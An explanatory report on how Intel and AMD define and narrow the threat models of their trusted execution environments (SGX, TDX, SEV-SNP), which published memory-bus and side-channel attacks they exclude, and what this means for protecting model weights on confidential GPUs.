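# How Intel and AMD exclude attacks from their trusted execution threat models, and what this means for model weights on GPUs

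## What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that protects code and data from being read or altered, even by the people who run the machine. Encryption has long protected data stored on a disk or crossing a network, and a TEE adds protection for data in use, meaning data that a program has loaded into memory and is working on. The main customers for TEEs rent cloud servers. In ordinary cloud computing, whoever controls the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines) can read every byte the tenants process. Intel and AMD sell server processors that prevent this, and NVIDIA sells GPUs that extend the protection to AI workloads. A developer can then put a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on someone else's hardware and in principle keep them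 secret.

Researchers have broken these products many times, in some cases in ways that no patch can fix. Intel and AMD have often responded that they do not claim the product resists the attack, or that software developers must prevent it. Readers need to know what the vendor claimed to judge such a response.

### Isolation, and from whom

In their 2022 survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Schneider, Masti and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of a TEE. Most of the designs they compared aim to provide some or all of four protections: a launch that an outsider can verify, isolation while the code runs, safe access to devices, and storage that only authorized programs can reopen. The attackers they list range from another tenant's program, through hostile operating systems, boot firmware and plug-in devices, to someone who inserts hardware on the memory bus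 and, finally, someone who opens the chip or disturbs its clock and voltage. No TEE design at the time defended against that last attacker.

For a cloud tenant, the most important attacker is the host, meaning the hypervisor, the firmware and the administrators who run the server. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what a hostile hypervisor can do to a guest (the tenant's virtual machine) under AMD's current design. It can read and write any region of host memory, choose which physical memory backs the guest, interrupt the guest, and pause, snapshot or resume it at will. The TEE should protect the guest's secrets despite all of this. No commercial TEE promises to keep the guest running, because the host can always switch the machine off. The tenant still has to trust the chip's maker and whatever code the tenant put inside the TEE.

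Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on the market since 2015, protect part of a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. A developer might place only the routine that handles a signing key in the enclave and leave the rest of the program and the operating system outside. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so a tenant can move existing software into it with few changes. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which arrived with the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors. AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES also encrypted its registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor, and SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) added protection against tampering. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, dates the first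 processors with SEV to 2017 and the first with SEV-SNP to 2021.

A bug anywhere inside the protected area can leak the secrets in it, and a CVM usually contains far more code than an enclave. A second survey titled *SoK* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating this as a rule, since researchers have begun to write small guest operating systems in memory-safe languages. The processor package is the outer boundary of both enclaves and CVMs. Data is plaintext in the cores and caches, and an engine on the chip encrypts it on the way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back.

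### Attestation

A remote tenant cannot directly tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. Attestation lets the tenant check, because the hardware signs a report on what is running and on what kind of chip. The relying party is whoever uses that report to decide whether to release secrets to the TEE.

The process begins with a measurement. As the host loads the guest's first pages into memory, a component outside the host's control computes a cryptographic hash over them. On AMD chips this component is a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor; in TDX it is a software module that Intel signs. If anyone changes a byte of the starting image, the hash comes out different. TDX also has registers for software that loads later. As Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, explain, each new entry x replaces a register's value R by

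R(new) = SHA384(R(old) ‖ x)

where SHA384 is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Nobody can feasibly steer R back to an earlier value, so a program that has gone into the record cannot erase its entry.

A measurement can detect changes only to what it covers. Li and colleagues describe a flaw that Wilke and others found in SEV-ES, whose measurement did not cover the addresses of the guest's boot firmware. A host could rearrange the firmware without changing the expected hash, then run its own code. SEV-SNP measures each page's address as well as its content.

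The report is then signed with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and certificates link this key to the manufacturer. AMD's Secure Processor signs the report directly. An Intel processor first attaches a code to the report that only the same machine can verify. An Intel-written enclave, the Quoting Enclave, then checks this code and replaces it with a signature that anyone can check, which produces a "quote".

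The relying party then checks that the report contains the random number it sent with its request, which rules out an old report. It also follows the certificates up to the manufacturer, checks the list of revoked keys, confirms that the firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

If everything matches, the relying party releases a secret. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes a guest that puts the hash of its public key into the report. The relying party can then encrypt a message to that key and know which guest can open it. The message might contain the key to an encrypted disk, for example. The guest's starting image is sent unencrypted, so it should contain no secrets.

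Attestation thus "delays and delegates the security decision" to the guest's owner, as AMD puts it in a slide. It establishes which code started, and on which chip and firmware, but not whether the code is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that a backdoored image also gets an accurate measurement.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

The memory modules are outside the processor package, where the host can access them. Suppose a guest stores a secret key there, along with a count of wrong password attempts, and locks the account after three.

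Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the key. It copies the memory and gets ciphertext.

Integrity means that the host cannot alter the counter unnoticed. The host cannot easily write a number of its choice without the memory encryption key, but it can overwrite the ciphertext with junk, which decrypts to a random value. A guest without integrity protection would take that value for the real count. Integrity protection makes the next read raise an error instead.

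Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written. Without it, the host can defeat a counter that limits wrong guesses. The host saves the counter's ciphertext when the count is zero and restores it after every two wrong guesses. The old ciphertext is genuine, so it passes an authenticity check, and the guessing can continue indefinitely.

Schneider and colleagues describe a separate mechanism for each protection. Encryption provides confidentiality. A message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum stored beside the data, exposes forged data. Freshness also requires a record of which version is current, usually counters arranged in a tree of hashes. The codes and counters take up storage and slow memory access. According to Li and colleagues, the first version of SGX, which had a small protected memory, offered integrity and freshness, while most designs for larger memories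 dropped these protections or made them optional.

CVMs recover part of the loss through access control. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records the owner of each page of memory, and the processor blocks a hypervisor that tries to write to a guest's page. AMD's stated principle is that a guest that can read a private page must read the value it last wrote, or else get an exception. The check prevents replay by software, because software has to access memory through the processor. An attacker who manipulates the memory bus directly bypasses the check, and AMD places such attacks on a running machine out of scope.

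Intel's TDX has two integrity modes. One relies on a single ownership bit per cache line (a small block of memory). The other adds a 28-bit message authentication code (MAC), which can detect changes made through direct physical access. A random forgery has about one chance in 268 million of passing. But the MAC covers only the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, and the ownership bit. None of these records when the data was written, so an old ciphertext still verifies with its old MAC. Cheng and colleagues therefore state that TDX has no defence against physical attacks that roll memory back.

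### What deterministic encryption gives

TDX and SEV-SNP both use deterministic memory encryption: the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's first SEV-SNP processors use an encryption mode called XEX, and later ones can use the closely related XTS. For a 16-byte block of plaintext P at address a, XEX computes

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where E is encryption with the AES cipher under the guest's key, T(a) is a mask derived from the address, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next.

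Because of the mask, identical data at two addresses gives unrelated ciphertexts, and if a host copies a block of ciphertext to a different address, the guest decrypts it to garbage. An observer without the key cannot compute P from C, but can watch one address and notice when the value there changes and when it returns to an earlier one. This alone leaks a lot about a variable with few possible values, and an attacker who knows what some of the ciphertexts stand for can build a dictionary from them.

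Intel and AMD can now prevent software outside a guest from reading the guest's ciphertext. In TDX, an outside program that reads a guest's memory gets only zeros. Newer AMD processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. A guest can require the feature at launch, and a relying party can check the attestation report to see whether it is active. Neither measure stops a physical device from recording ciphertext on the memory bus. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that SGX on consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because its mask changed with every write. Intel discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons.

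### Adding a GPU

A GPU TEE is a GPU in confidential computing mode, and it must be attached to a CVM on the host processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP for AMD.

Suppose an owner has stored encrypted model weights on a rented server. The host starts a CVM and assigns a GPU to it. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware. The GPU then attests its identity and firmware, and it can run programs only once that attestation succeeds. The owner checks the CVM's report and either checks the GPU's report too or relies on the measured software in the CVM to do so. The owner then releases the decryption key to the CVM. The CVM decrypts the weights, encrypts them again under the session key and places them in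 a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches them from the buffer and decrypts them into its own protected memory.

This link is better encrypted than main memory. The encryption uses a value that changes with every message, so repeated data looks different each time, and an authentication tag lets the receiver reject messages that were altered or replayed. But the owner's key and the decrypted weights both pass through the CVM first, where their protection depends on what Nertney and Mandakolathur call "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". An attacker who breaks the CVM can take the weights without touching the GPU. NVIDIA's own threat list leaves out sophisticated physical attacks.

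### Threat models and three answers to a break

A threat model is the vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks a product should resist. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP is a table that marks each threat as mitigated, optionally mitigated or not mitigated. SEV-SNP is meant to protect against analysis of memory chips away from the running machine, but not against manipulation of the memory bus while the guest runs. AMD cautions on the white paper's cover page that all its descriptions, including those of protections, are goals rather than guarantees.

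In the cloud, the company that operates the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that when the threat model excludes physical attacks, customers have to trust that company with the machine even though the model treats it as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor.

When researchers report a break, the vendor can repair it, declare it out of scope, or assign it to the developer.

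A repair usually means new firmware or new microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor. It comes with a security bulletin and normally a CVE identifier, which identifies the flaw in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A CVE identifier does not show that a fix exists. The version number is more useful to a relying party, because attestation reports it and the relying party can reject machines that have not updated. In AMD's SEV-SNP, the chip derives its signing key by using hash functions to combine its firmware version numbers with a secret fused into the chip, so old firmware cannot produce the signature of newer firmware.

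That guarantee holds only while the secret stays hidden. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the signing key from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can forge attestation reports for that chip, so a valid signature over the latest version number proves very little.

A vendor that rules an attack out of scope may publish a bulletin without a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes how a privileged attacker with physical access to the motherboard could compromise a guest's confidentiality and integrity by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The bulletin refers readers to the table in the white paper and says AMD "does not plan to release any mitigations", so a relying party has no new version number to require. AMD does sometimes respond to attacks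 of this type. After BadRAM, another aliasing attack, it added a check at boot, and the attestation report now shows whether the check ran.

When a vendor leaves a problem to developers, it offers them only coding guidance, usually about side channels, which leak information through timing, access patterns, power use or similar effects of a computation. AMD writes that its hardware does not specifically prevent certain side-channel attacks, and that developers of sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, should write it in a way that helps prevent them. In practice that means constant-time code, whose timing, branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret values. Schneider and colleagues found the same position in most commercial TEEs. Every developer then has to do this work separately, and attestation cannot show whether they did it well. Attestation identifies the code, but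 the relying party must learn from another source whether that code follows the guidance. Under any of these designs, tenants are also responsible for ordinary bugs in their own programs.

The choice among the answers depends partly on what a vendor can still change after the sale. The vendor can update firmware and microcode to add a check, clear a buffer between tenants or switch off a risky feature. But the memory encryption engine is circuitry, and an update cannot make it use a fresh value for every write, because the chip would need storage for each value and circuits to fetch and verify it. *TEE Anchor* likewise concludes that fixing two 2025 attacks on the memory bus requires a modified engine inside the processor. Customers can get one only by buying a later generation of chip, so servers already in data centres will keep the old engine.

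## Telling a narrowed threat model from a restated one

When a vendor declares an attack out of scope, customers want to know whether the vendor ever promised to resist it. After researchers published three attacks on the memory bus in autumn 2025, commentators gave opposite answers. According to *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post by the test equipment maker Keysight, the threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks". The security writer Schneier (2025) argued in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against precisely this kind of access. Each claim holds for only some products. Intel designed the first version of SGX to withstand attackers on the memory bus, while AMD excluded at least some of them when it introduced SEV-SNP.

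### A definition and a test

A threat model narrows when a vendor stops claiming a protection it previously claimed for the same product or for an earlier product with the same name. Earlier products count because Intel and AMD keep names such as SGX and SEV across hardware generations with different protections, and customers carry their expectations from one generation to the next.

To apply the definition, a reader needs to know what the vendor claimed, when, and for which product generation and operating mode. The reader also needs to know whether the exclusion is older than the attack. Researchers usually tell the vendor about an attack months before they publish it, so an exclusion that first appears during those months does not predate the attack.

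| Case | Earlier claim | Exclusion | Narrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old exclusion repeated | None covering the attack | Older than the attack, and clearly covers it | No |
| Promise dropped in a new generation | An earlier product of the same name resisted the attack | Arrives with the new product | Yes |
| Old exclusion read more widely | In dispute | Older than the attack, but may not cover it | Yes, if an earlier claim covered the attack |
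| Threat model that grew | Weaker than the present one | Removed for the newer product | No |

A vendor that has neither claimed nor excluded protection against an attack withdraws no claim if it declines to fix the problem, although its customers had no warning. AMD's caution that its descriptions are goals and not guarantees makes little difference. Customers can still learn from a stated goal which attacks the design is supposed to resist, and a vendor can drop a goal as well as a guarantee.

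### What SGX lost on the way to servers

Intel's original promise for SGX is recorded in a 2016 design paper by Gueron, one of Intel's engineers, titled *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*. Gueron assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the machine and can read, modify, copy and replay the contents of memory. The encryption engine had to provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness against that attacker. Gueron excluded traffic analysis, so an observer could still learn when the processor wrote to memory and at which addresses. Schwarz and Gruss, two academics who study attacks on processors, understood the promise in the same way. In *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, they describe an SGX threat model that includes physical reading and modification of memory but leaves defending against side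 channels to the developer.

Replay protection mattered for attestation as well as for data. Gueron explained that without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted memory, and later copy the recording over part of a genuine enclave. The forged code would then run while the processor reported the genuine enclave's identity.

The engine prevented this by giving each 64-byte line of protected memory a version counter that went up with every write. The encryption used both the address and the counter, so the same data written twice gave two different ciphertexts. A MAC covered the ciphertext, the address and the counter, so an old line failed the check unless the attacker also restored its old counter. The counters were also in untrusted memory, so the engine protected each group of them with another MAC and a counter one level higher. It repeated this at each level up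 to a small set of counters on the chip, which the attacker could not reach. If any check failed, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller until the machine restarted with new keys.

Because of this overhead, the protected region was only 128 MB by default, including the space for the counters and MACs. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a larger protected memory, puts the practical limit at 128 to 256 MB. That was enough for a routine that handles a signing key, but developers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves. An extra level of counters would have protected eight times as much memory, but fetching and checking them would have added traffic.

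Intel removed the tree of counters from its multi-socket servers. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, which encrypts memory with AES-XTS, the deterministic mode that TDX also uses. Encryption now adds only a small delay to each memory access. According to *SecScale*, enclaves on these servers can use up to 512 GB, 2,000 to 4,000 times the old limit. Intel kept the programming interface unchanged so that existing SGX programs would run on the new servers.

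Johnson and colleagues openly compared the two designs and claimed the same protection against software attackers as before. The old engine could detect hostile software that reached enclave memory through a second address. Intel added other checks because the new engine could not. A spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory now records whether an enclave wrote each line, and ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value. Trusted firmware also checks at boot that no two addresses inside the enclave region refer to the same memory location.

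They marked integrity and replay protection as lost against physical attackers. They still claimed confidentiality, but a footnote limits this to attackers who see the ciphertext only once, and not while the system is changing the data. The claim therefore covers a thief who removes a memory module, but not someone who uses a device on the bus of a running server to read the ciphertext repeatedly.

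After the change, Intel's threat model still included some physical attacks on the motherboard. Johnson and colleagues noted that the wires linking the processors in a two-processor server are exposed and open to attack. Intel gave enclave traffic on that link confidentiality, integrity and replay protection. This takes less overhead than the physical protection Intel dropped for memory, because messages on a link need no permanently stored counters, whereas memory needs a counter for every line.

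Under the test, this is a promise dropped in a new generation. The paper first appeared on Intel's website in March 2021, according to a footnote in it. In 2024, *SecScale* described replay attacks on server SGX as possible, so outsiders knew about the limit before the attacks of 2025. But the notice was easy to miss. Johnson and colleagues open by describing cloud operators who want to tell customers that they need not trust the operator to keep their data private, and the table with the lost protections is on the fifth page. A developer who moved an enclave from a desktop to a server would have seen the same product name and interface.

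When two of the 2025 attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke server SGX, Intel cited the 2021 paper and declined to issue a CVE identifier. WireTap records ciphertext repeatedly, which the footnote excludes. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses, and Intel had already stopped claiming physical integrity and replay protection. Intel was therefore restating an old exclusion for server SGX. A customer who still expected the 2016 design's protection had lost it four years earlier.

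Intel (2026) has since restated its claims in a technical paper on memory protection, first issued in November 2025. The paper covers SGX and TDX and distinguishes the logical integrity mode, which uses an ownership bit, from the cryptographic mode, which adds a MAC.

| Protection against physical attackers | SGX with counters | Server SGX, 2021 | Logical mode, 2026 | Cryptographic mode, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
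| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, if the attacker sees the ciphertext only once | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | No | Partial |
| Replay protection | Yes | No | No | No |

For confidentiality, Intel changed "Yes" to "Partial" and kept almost the same footnote, adding an explicit mention of dictionary attacks. The limit had been there since 2021, although the change from "Yes" to "Partial" alone looks like a narrowing after the 2025 attacks. The partial integrity protection in cryptographic mode restores a little of what Intel originally promised. Intel recommends that mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

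### Whether AMD excluded passive reading

AMD covered physical attacks in one short paragraph and two table rows of its January 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP. It wrote that its technology can block certain physical attacks, such as cold boot, in which someone analyses memory chips away from the running machine. It placed "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", such as attacks on the memory bus while the virtual machine is running, out of scope. AMD reasoned that these attacks are very complex and need considerable local access and resources.

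The table has rows for "Offline DRAM analysis", with cold boot as the example, and "Active DRAM corruption", with bus manipulation as the example. Rust Digger's *Protections*, a page of software documentation, reproduces the table with its marks. AMD marked offline analysis as mitigated in SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and active corruption as mitigated in none of them.

Battering RAM manipulates the bus of a running machine, so it belongs under active corruption. AMD claimed only that SEV-SNP prevents "software-based integrity attacks". The attack works by memory aliasing, which AMD marked as mitigated in SEV-SNP, but AMD described that threat as a hypervisor mapping two guest pages to one physical page. AMD was therefore repeating an old exclusion when it cited the table against Battering RAM in September 2025.

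TEE.fail, which followed four weeks later, fits neither row of the table. Its attacker records ciphertext on a running bus without changing anything, which is neither offline memory analysis nor memory corruption. In its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that the researchers had compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data at runtime. It planned no mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope", and it cited the same table.

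AMD can reasonably argue that it restated its threat model rather than narrowed it. Its example in the 2020 paragraph was an attack on the bus of a running machine, which a reader could take to cover any device on the bus. The reason AMD gave, that the attack requires local access and special equipment, also applies to a recording device. Cold boot was the only physical attack AMD said it could block. Customers also had some warning that ciphertext can leak information, because AMD (2022) had published guidance for "mitigating effects of ciphertext visibility". However, the outside party named in that guidance's introduction is the hypervisor, not a device on the bus.

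The wording of the white paper counts against AMD. AMD discussed confidentiality and integrity under separate headings and defined an integrity attack as one that leaves memory with values the virtual machine did not intend. Recording traffic on the bus does not fit that definition because it changes no values. The table also cannot support a general exclusion of physical attacks, because it marks cold boot, which is a physical attack, as mitigated.

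AMD had also claimed protection against this kind of observer elsewhere. *AMD x86 Memory Encryption Technologies* (Kaplan, 2016), a set of slides by an AMD security architect, listed "Probe the physical DRAM interface" among the attacks that AMD's memory encryption and SEV defend against. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) repeated the claim 21 months after the 2020 white paper, which suggests that the white paper had not replaced it. The 2021 paper stated that full memory encryption gives "strong protection against cold boot, DRAM interface snooping, and similar types of attacks", and that SEV provides the same physical protection. Its threat model for SEV included an attacker with physical access to the memory chips.

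AMD could still argue that Kaplan and colleagues made the claim for SEV, while the TEE.fail bulletin concerns SEV-SNP. But AMD presented SEV-SNP as SEV with further protections, so a customer had no reason to expect less from it. AMD could also argue that "strong protection" is not complete protection, and that a device on the bus still sees only ciphertext, from which the attacker has to work out the data. The second argument would be more convincing if AMD had not itself described the result as a compromise of confidentiality.

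On its own, the 2020 white paper does not classify passive reading. Given the 2021 paper as well, AMD's answer to TEE.fail widens an old exclusion and withdraws a protection that AMD had claimed in print. AMD therefore narrowed its threat model, though less clearly than Intel did, because AMD never published a comparison that marked the protection as lost.

AMD has used the wider reading again. Its August bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), placed an attack on AMD's Secure Processor outside the threat model and said that the attack requires physical access. AMD fixed the problem anyway, and had released most of the firmware updates months before the bulletin. BadRAM, which tampers with the chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor, also received a bulletin and a CVE identifier, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers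 access encrypted data*.

### From a vulnerable hypervisor to a malicious one

AMD expanded its threat model for hostile software over the same years. In the 2020 white paper, AMD described the hypervisor it assumed for SEV and SEV-ES as "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intend to attack its guests but may contain bugs that an intruder can exploit. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumed that the hypervisor, the host's boot firmware, device drivers, attached devices and other virtual machines are all malicious and may work together.

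Of the 19 threats in the table, AMD listed four as mitigated in SEV, five in SEV-ES and ten in SEV-SNP. It listed four more as optionally mitigated in SEV-SNP. The additions in SEV-SNP include all four integrity threats: replay, corruption, aliasing and remapping.

Remapping shows why defending against a malicious hypervisor required new hardware. After a guest writes to a page of memory, the hypervisor can point the guest's address at a different physical page, so the guest no longer sees what it wrote. SEV and SEV-ES have no protection against this. In SEV-SNP, the processor clears a "validated" bit when the hypervisor assigns a page to a guest, and only the guest can set the bit again. The bit is not set on a substituted page, so the guest gets an exception instead of the wrong data, provided that it never validates two pages for the same address.

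The larger threat model does not extend to older products. PowerHooK, an attack that extracts secrets from power measurements, works on both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. AMD replied that the threat model for SEV-ES excludes a fully malicious hypervisor. That exclusion does not apply to SEV-SNP, so for SEV-SNP AMD pointed to a supported configuration and noted that the attack depends on access to the processor's power-reporting interface.

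Customers of the original SEV have some grounds to complain about the phrase "benign but vulnerable". Kaplan's 2016 slides describe SEV in one place as protection against a "vulnerable" hypervisor, but in another as protection against an "untrusted" hypervisor and tampering by administrators. In 2021, Kaplan and colleagues still wrote that a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access a guest's data. Someone who bought SEV because of those statements could fairly regard the milder attacker in the 2020 white paper as a narrowing of SEV's threat model, even though the same paper announced a larger one for SEV-SNP.

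AMD has to treat an attack on SEV-SNP by the host's administrator as a flaw in its product. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware. An administrator could exploit this flaw to change how some Zen 5 processors route accesses to device memory, and so compromise a guest's integrity. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE identifier and committed to firmware fixes.

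A vendor can also add protections without renaming the product. In the 2020 table, AMD marked tracking guests through performance counters as unmitigated in all three products. AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to a toolkit for measuring such side channels, still calls them out of scope, but it also points to new features on Zen 5 processors, one of which virtualizes the performance counters.

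## Side channels left to the software developer

AMD ended its reply to SNPeek by advising programmers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel gave developers a similar task in the early years of SGX. Both companies treat most side channels as a problem in the program that leaks. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a hostile host can observe and how much of it a programmer can hide.

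### What the host can observe

A program in a TEE uses memory, caches and processor time that the host controls. Encryption hides the data, but the host can watch how the program uses these resources, which often depends on the data.

Page faults are the simplest example. The host keeps tables that map a guest's memory, usually in pages of 4 KB. If the host marks a page as absent, the guest's next access to it causes a fault, and the host learns which page the guest tried to access. Researchers described this technique in 2015 as a controlled-channel attack. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* repeats one of their examples, a program with one function that greets men and another that greets women. If the functions are on different pages, the host learns the user's sex from the page that faults. Longer sequences of faults reveal more. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (Wang, Chen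 and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2015 attack recovered text documents and the outlines of images that popular software libraries were processing.

Cache attacks reveal the guest's memory accesses in units of 64 bytes. The host fills part of a cache that it shares with the guest, lets the guest run, and then times its own accesses to infer which entries the guest displaced.

In single-stepping, the host interrupts the guest after every instruction. If a program executes five instructions when a secret bit is one and two when it is zero, the host can learn the bit by counting the steps. The host can also take other measurements after each instruction, which makes them more precise. Researchers had used SGX-Step, a single-stepping tool for SGX, in 33 publications by the time *SEV-Step: A Single-Stepping Framework for AMD-SEV* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterpart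 for AMD's guests.

Performance counters are processor registers that count events such as executed instructions and taken branches. Intel's processors halt them while an SGX enclave runs, but AMD's keep counting while an SEV guest runs. Cloud providers use these counts to find bottlenecks and detect malicious software.

Another tenant on the same server can also attempt cache attacks, but its measurements are much noisier than the host's. The host can reduce this noise by reserving a core for the victim, fixing the clock speed and choosing when the victim pauses. It also has full access to the performance counters, which Linux denies to unprivileged users by default. On an ordinary machine, the operating system or hypervisor would need none of this because it could read the program's memory directly. Page faults became a useful source of secrets only when TEEs removed that access, so most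 existing software has no defence against them.

### What the vendors said, and when

By 2017, Intel had acknowledged that SGX does not defend against side channels that use power statistics, cache misses, branch timing, or page accesses observed through page tables. Wang and colleagues quote Intel's advice that software vendors should "design the enclave in a way that prevents the leaking of side-channel information", and conclude that major hardware changes were unlikely, although Intel was working with academics and open-source projects on mitigations.

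In its January 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD listed cache attacks, page-level tracking and performance counters as separate threats and claimed no protection against any of them. It reasoned that a host can use access patterns and counters to identify the code a guest is running, but that the data is usually more sensitive than the code. It added that future products might protect against some of this fingerprinting.

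AMD has repeated the exclusion several times since. In *TDXRay* (2026), its response to researchers who traced the memory accesses of Intel TDX guests, AMD called the techniques out of scope for SEV-SNP and again recommended constant-time algorithms. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* also relies on the published threat model. The research paper *TDXRay* (2026) notes that Intel's threat model explicitly excludes side channels of this type.

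In these answers, Intel and AMD repeat old exclusions for page faults, caches and counters. AMD's 2020 text predates the attacks on SEV-SNP described below, and Intel had excluded the main channels for SGX years before TDX existed. Neither company withdrew an earlier claim, so neither narrowed its threat model. The ciphertext side channel is harder to classify because AMD's 2020 table does not list it.

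### The argument for making developers responsible

The vendors reason that a side channel reveals a secret only if the program behaves differently depending on that secret. The developer can rewrite the program to behave the same way whatever the secret is, so the vendors hold the developer responsible for preventing the leak.

AMD relied on the premise in *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*, which concerns circuitry that fetches data before a program requests it. AMD wrote that the targeted code may leak a secret if a branch or its pattern of memory loads depends on that secret. Schneider and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel, add that side channels usually come from shared hardware and are not often specific to enclaves. The ordinary coding defences therefore also apply inside a TEE.

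Even if developers can prevent a leak, they should be responsible for doing so only if neither the chip maker nor the host's software could prevent it more easily and reliably. The argument for leaving side channels to developers is therefore stronger for some programs and channels than for others.

### Cryptographic libraries

The argument is strongest for cryptographic libraries, because their code is small, specialists maintain it, and the rules for constant-time code are well understood. *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) concludes that properly written constant-time code protects secret data against both cache attacks and single-stepping.

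Partial measures are less dependable. Some early defences for SGX looked for the burst of interrupts that page-fault attacks cause. Wang and colleagues recovered a 512-bit signing key with about 1,300 interrupts, compared with 71,000 for the page-fault method. The victim program generated thousands of interrupts in normal use. Other defences put all sensitive code and data on one page, but the researchers could observe accesses within a page, in units of 64 bytes.

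Even specialists leave small leaks. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, studied how two widely used libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL, create ECDSA signatures. Each signature uses a new secret number k, and the signer computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key, h is the hash of the message, r is a public value derived from k, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for one signature can solve the equation for d. Partial information about k over many signatures can also be enough. Both libraries executed slightly different instructions for some values of k, and this leaked part of the number.

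TDX has a defence that should have made such a small difference hard to observe. After an interrupt, the TDX module (the Intel-signed software between host and guest) checks whether the guest has run for a normal length of time or moved far enough through its code. If it has done neither, the module runs the guest for a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the host.

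Wilke and colleagues defeated this defence in two ways. They distorted the module's measure of elapsed time so it treated single-stepping as normal execution, and used this to extract keys from OpenSSL. They also found that the defence leaves traces in the cache, from which the host can count the guest's instructions. They used this second technique, which they named StumbleStepping, to extract keys from wolfSSL.

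In Intel's *TDXDown* (2024), published a year after the researchers reported the attacks, Intel said it had fixed the first technique in version 1.5.06 of the module, and rated the flaw's severity 2.5 out of 10. It placed StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defence and assigned it no CVE identifier. Intel also said that the libraries had their own vulnerabilities, which might be exploitable without TDX and which their maintainers needed to fix.

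Intel was right that the libraries leaked, but other researchers had already found the wolfSSL leak and judged it too small to exploit. Wilke and colleagues could exploit it only because they controlled the host. wolfSSL released a fix and assigned a CVE identifier. OpenSSL acknowledged its leak and began work on a fix, but it does not assign CVE identifiers to side channels that require an attacker on the same physical machine. In a TEE, the host is always on the same machine. A processor vendor can therefore leave a leak to a library project that does not classify it as a vulnerability.

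### A whole virtual machine

The advice to write constant-time code undercuts the main convenience of a CVM, which is that it runs existing software almost unchanged. A virtual machine contains an operating system and many programs whose developers never considered a hostile host.

In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues tested how much such a host could learn from AMD's performance counters. They examined 335 event types and found that the hypervisor could observe 228 of them while an SEV-SNP guest ran. They then single-stepped the guest, read the counters, and compared the results with a copy of the guest's program to determine which way the guest went at each branch.

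Gast and colleagues first attacked RSA signing in the library Mbed TLS. They recovered all ten of their 4096-bit test keys, each from a single signature and in less than eight minutes. They then attacked a program that checks six-digit login codes, and needed 31.1 guesses on average, compared with about 500,000 without the leak. They also recovered the long-term secret behind the codes, because the routine that converts it from text to binary, which few programmers would treat as cryptographic code, did not run in constant time.

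The fourth target was HQC, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Counters for division operations revealed the length of the results, which was enough to attack the secret key. An earlier team had looked for the same leak through timing on this generation of processor and found no usable difference, so a developer who measured only the code's running time could have concluded that the code was safe.

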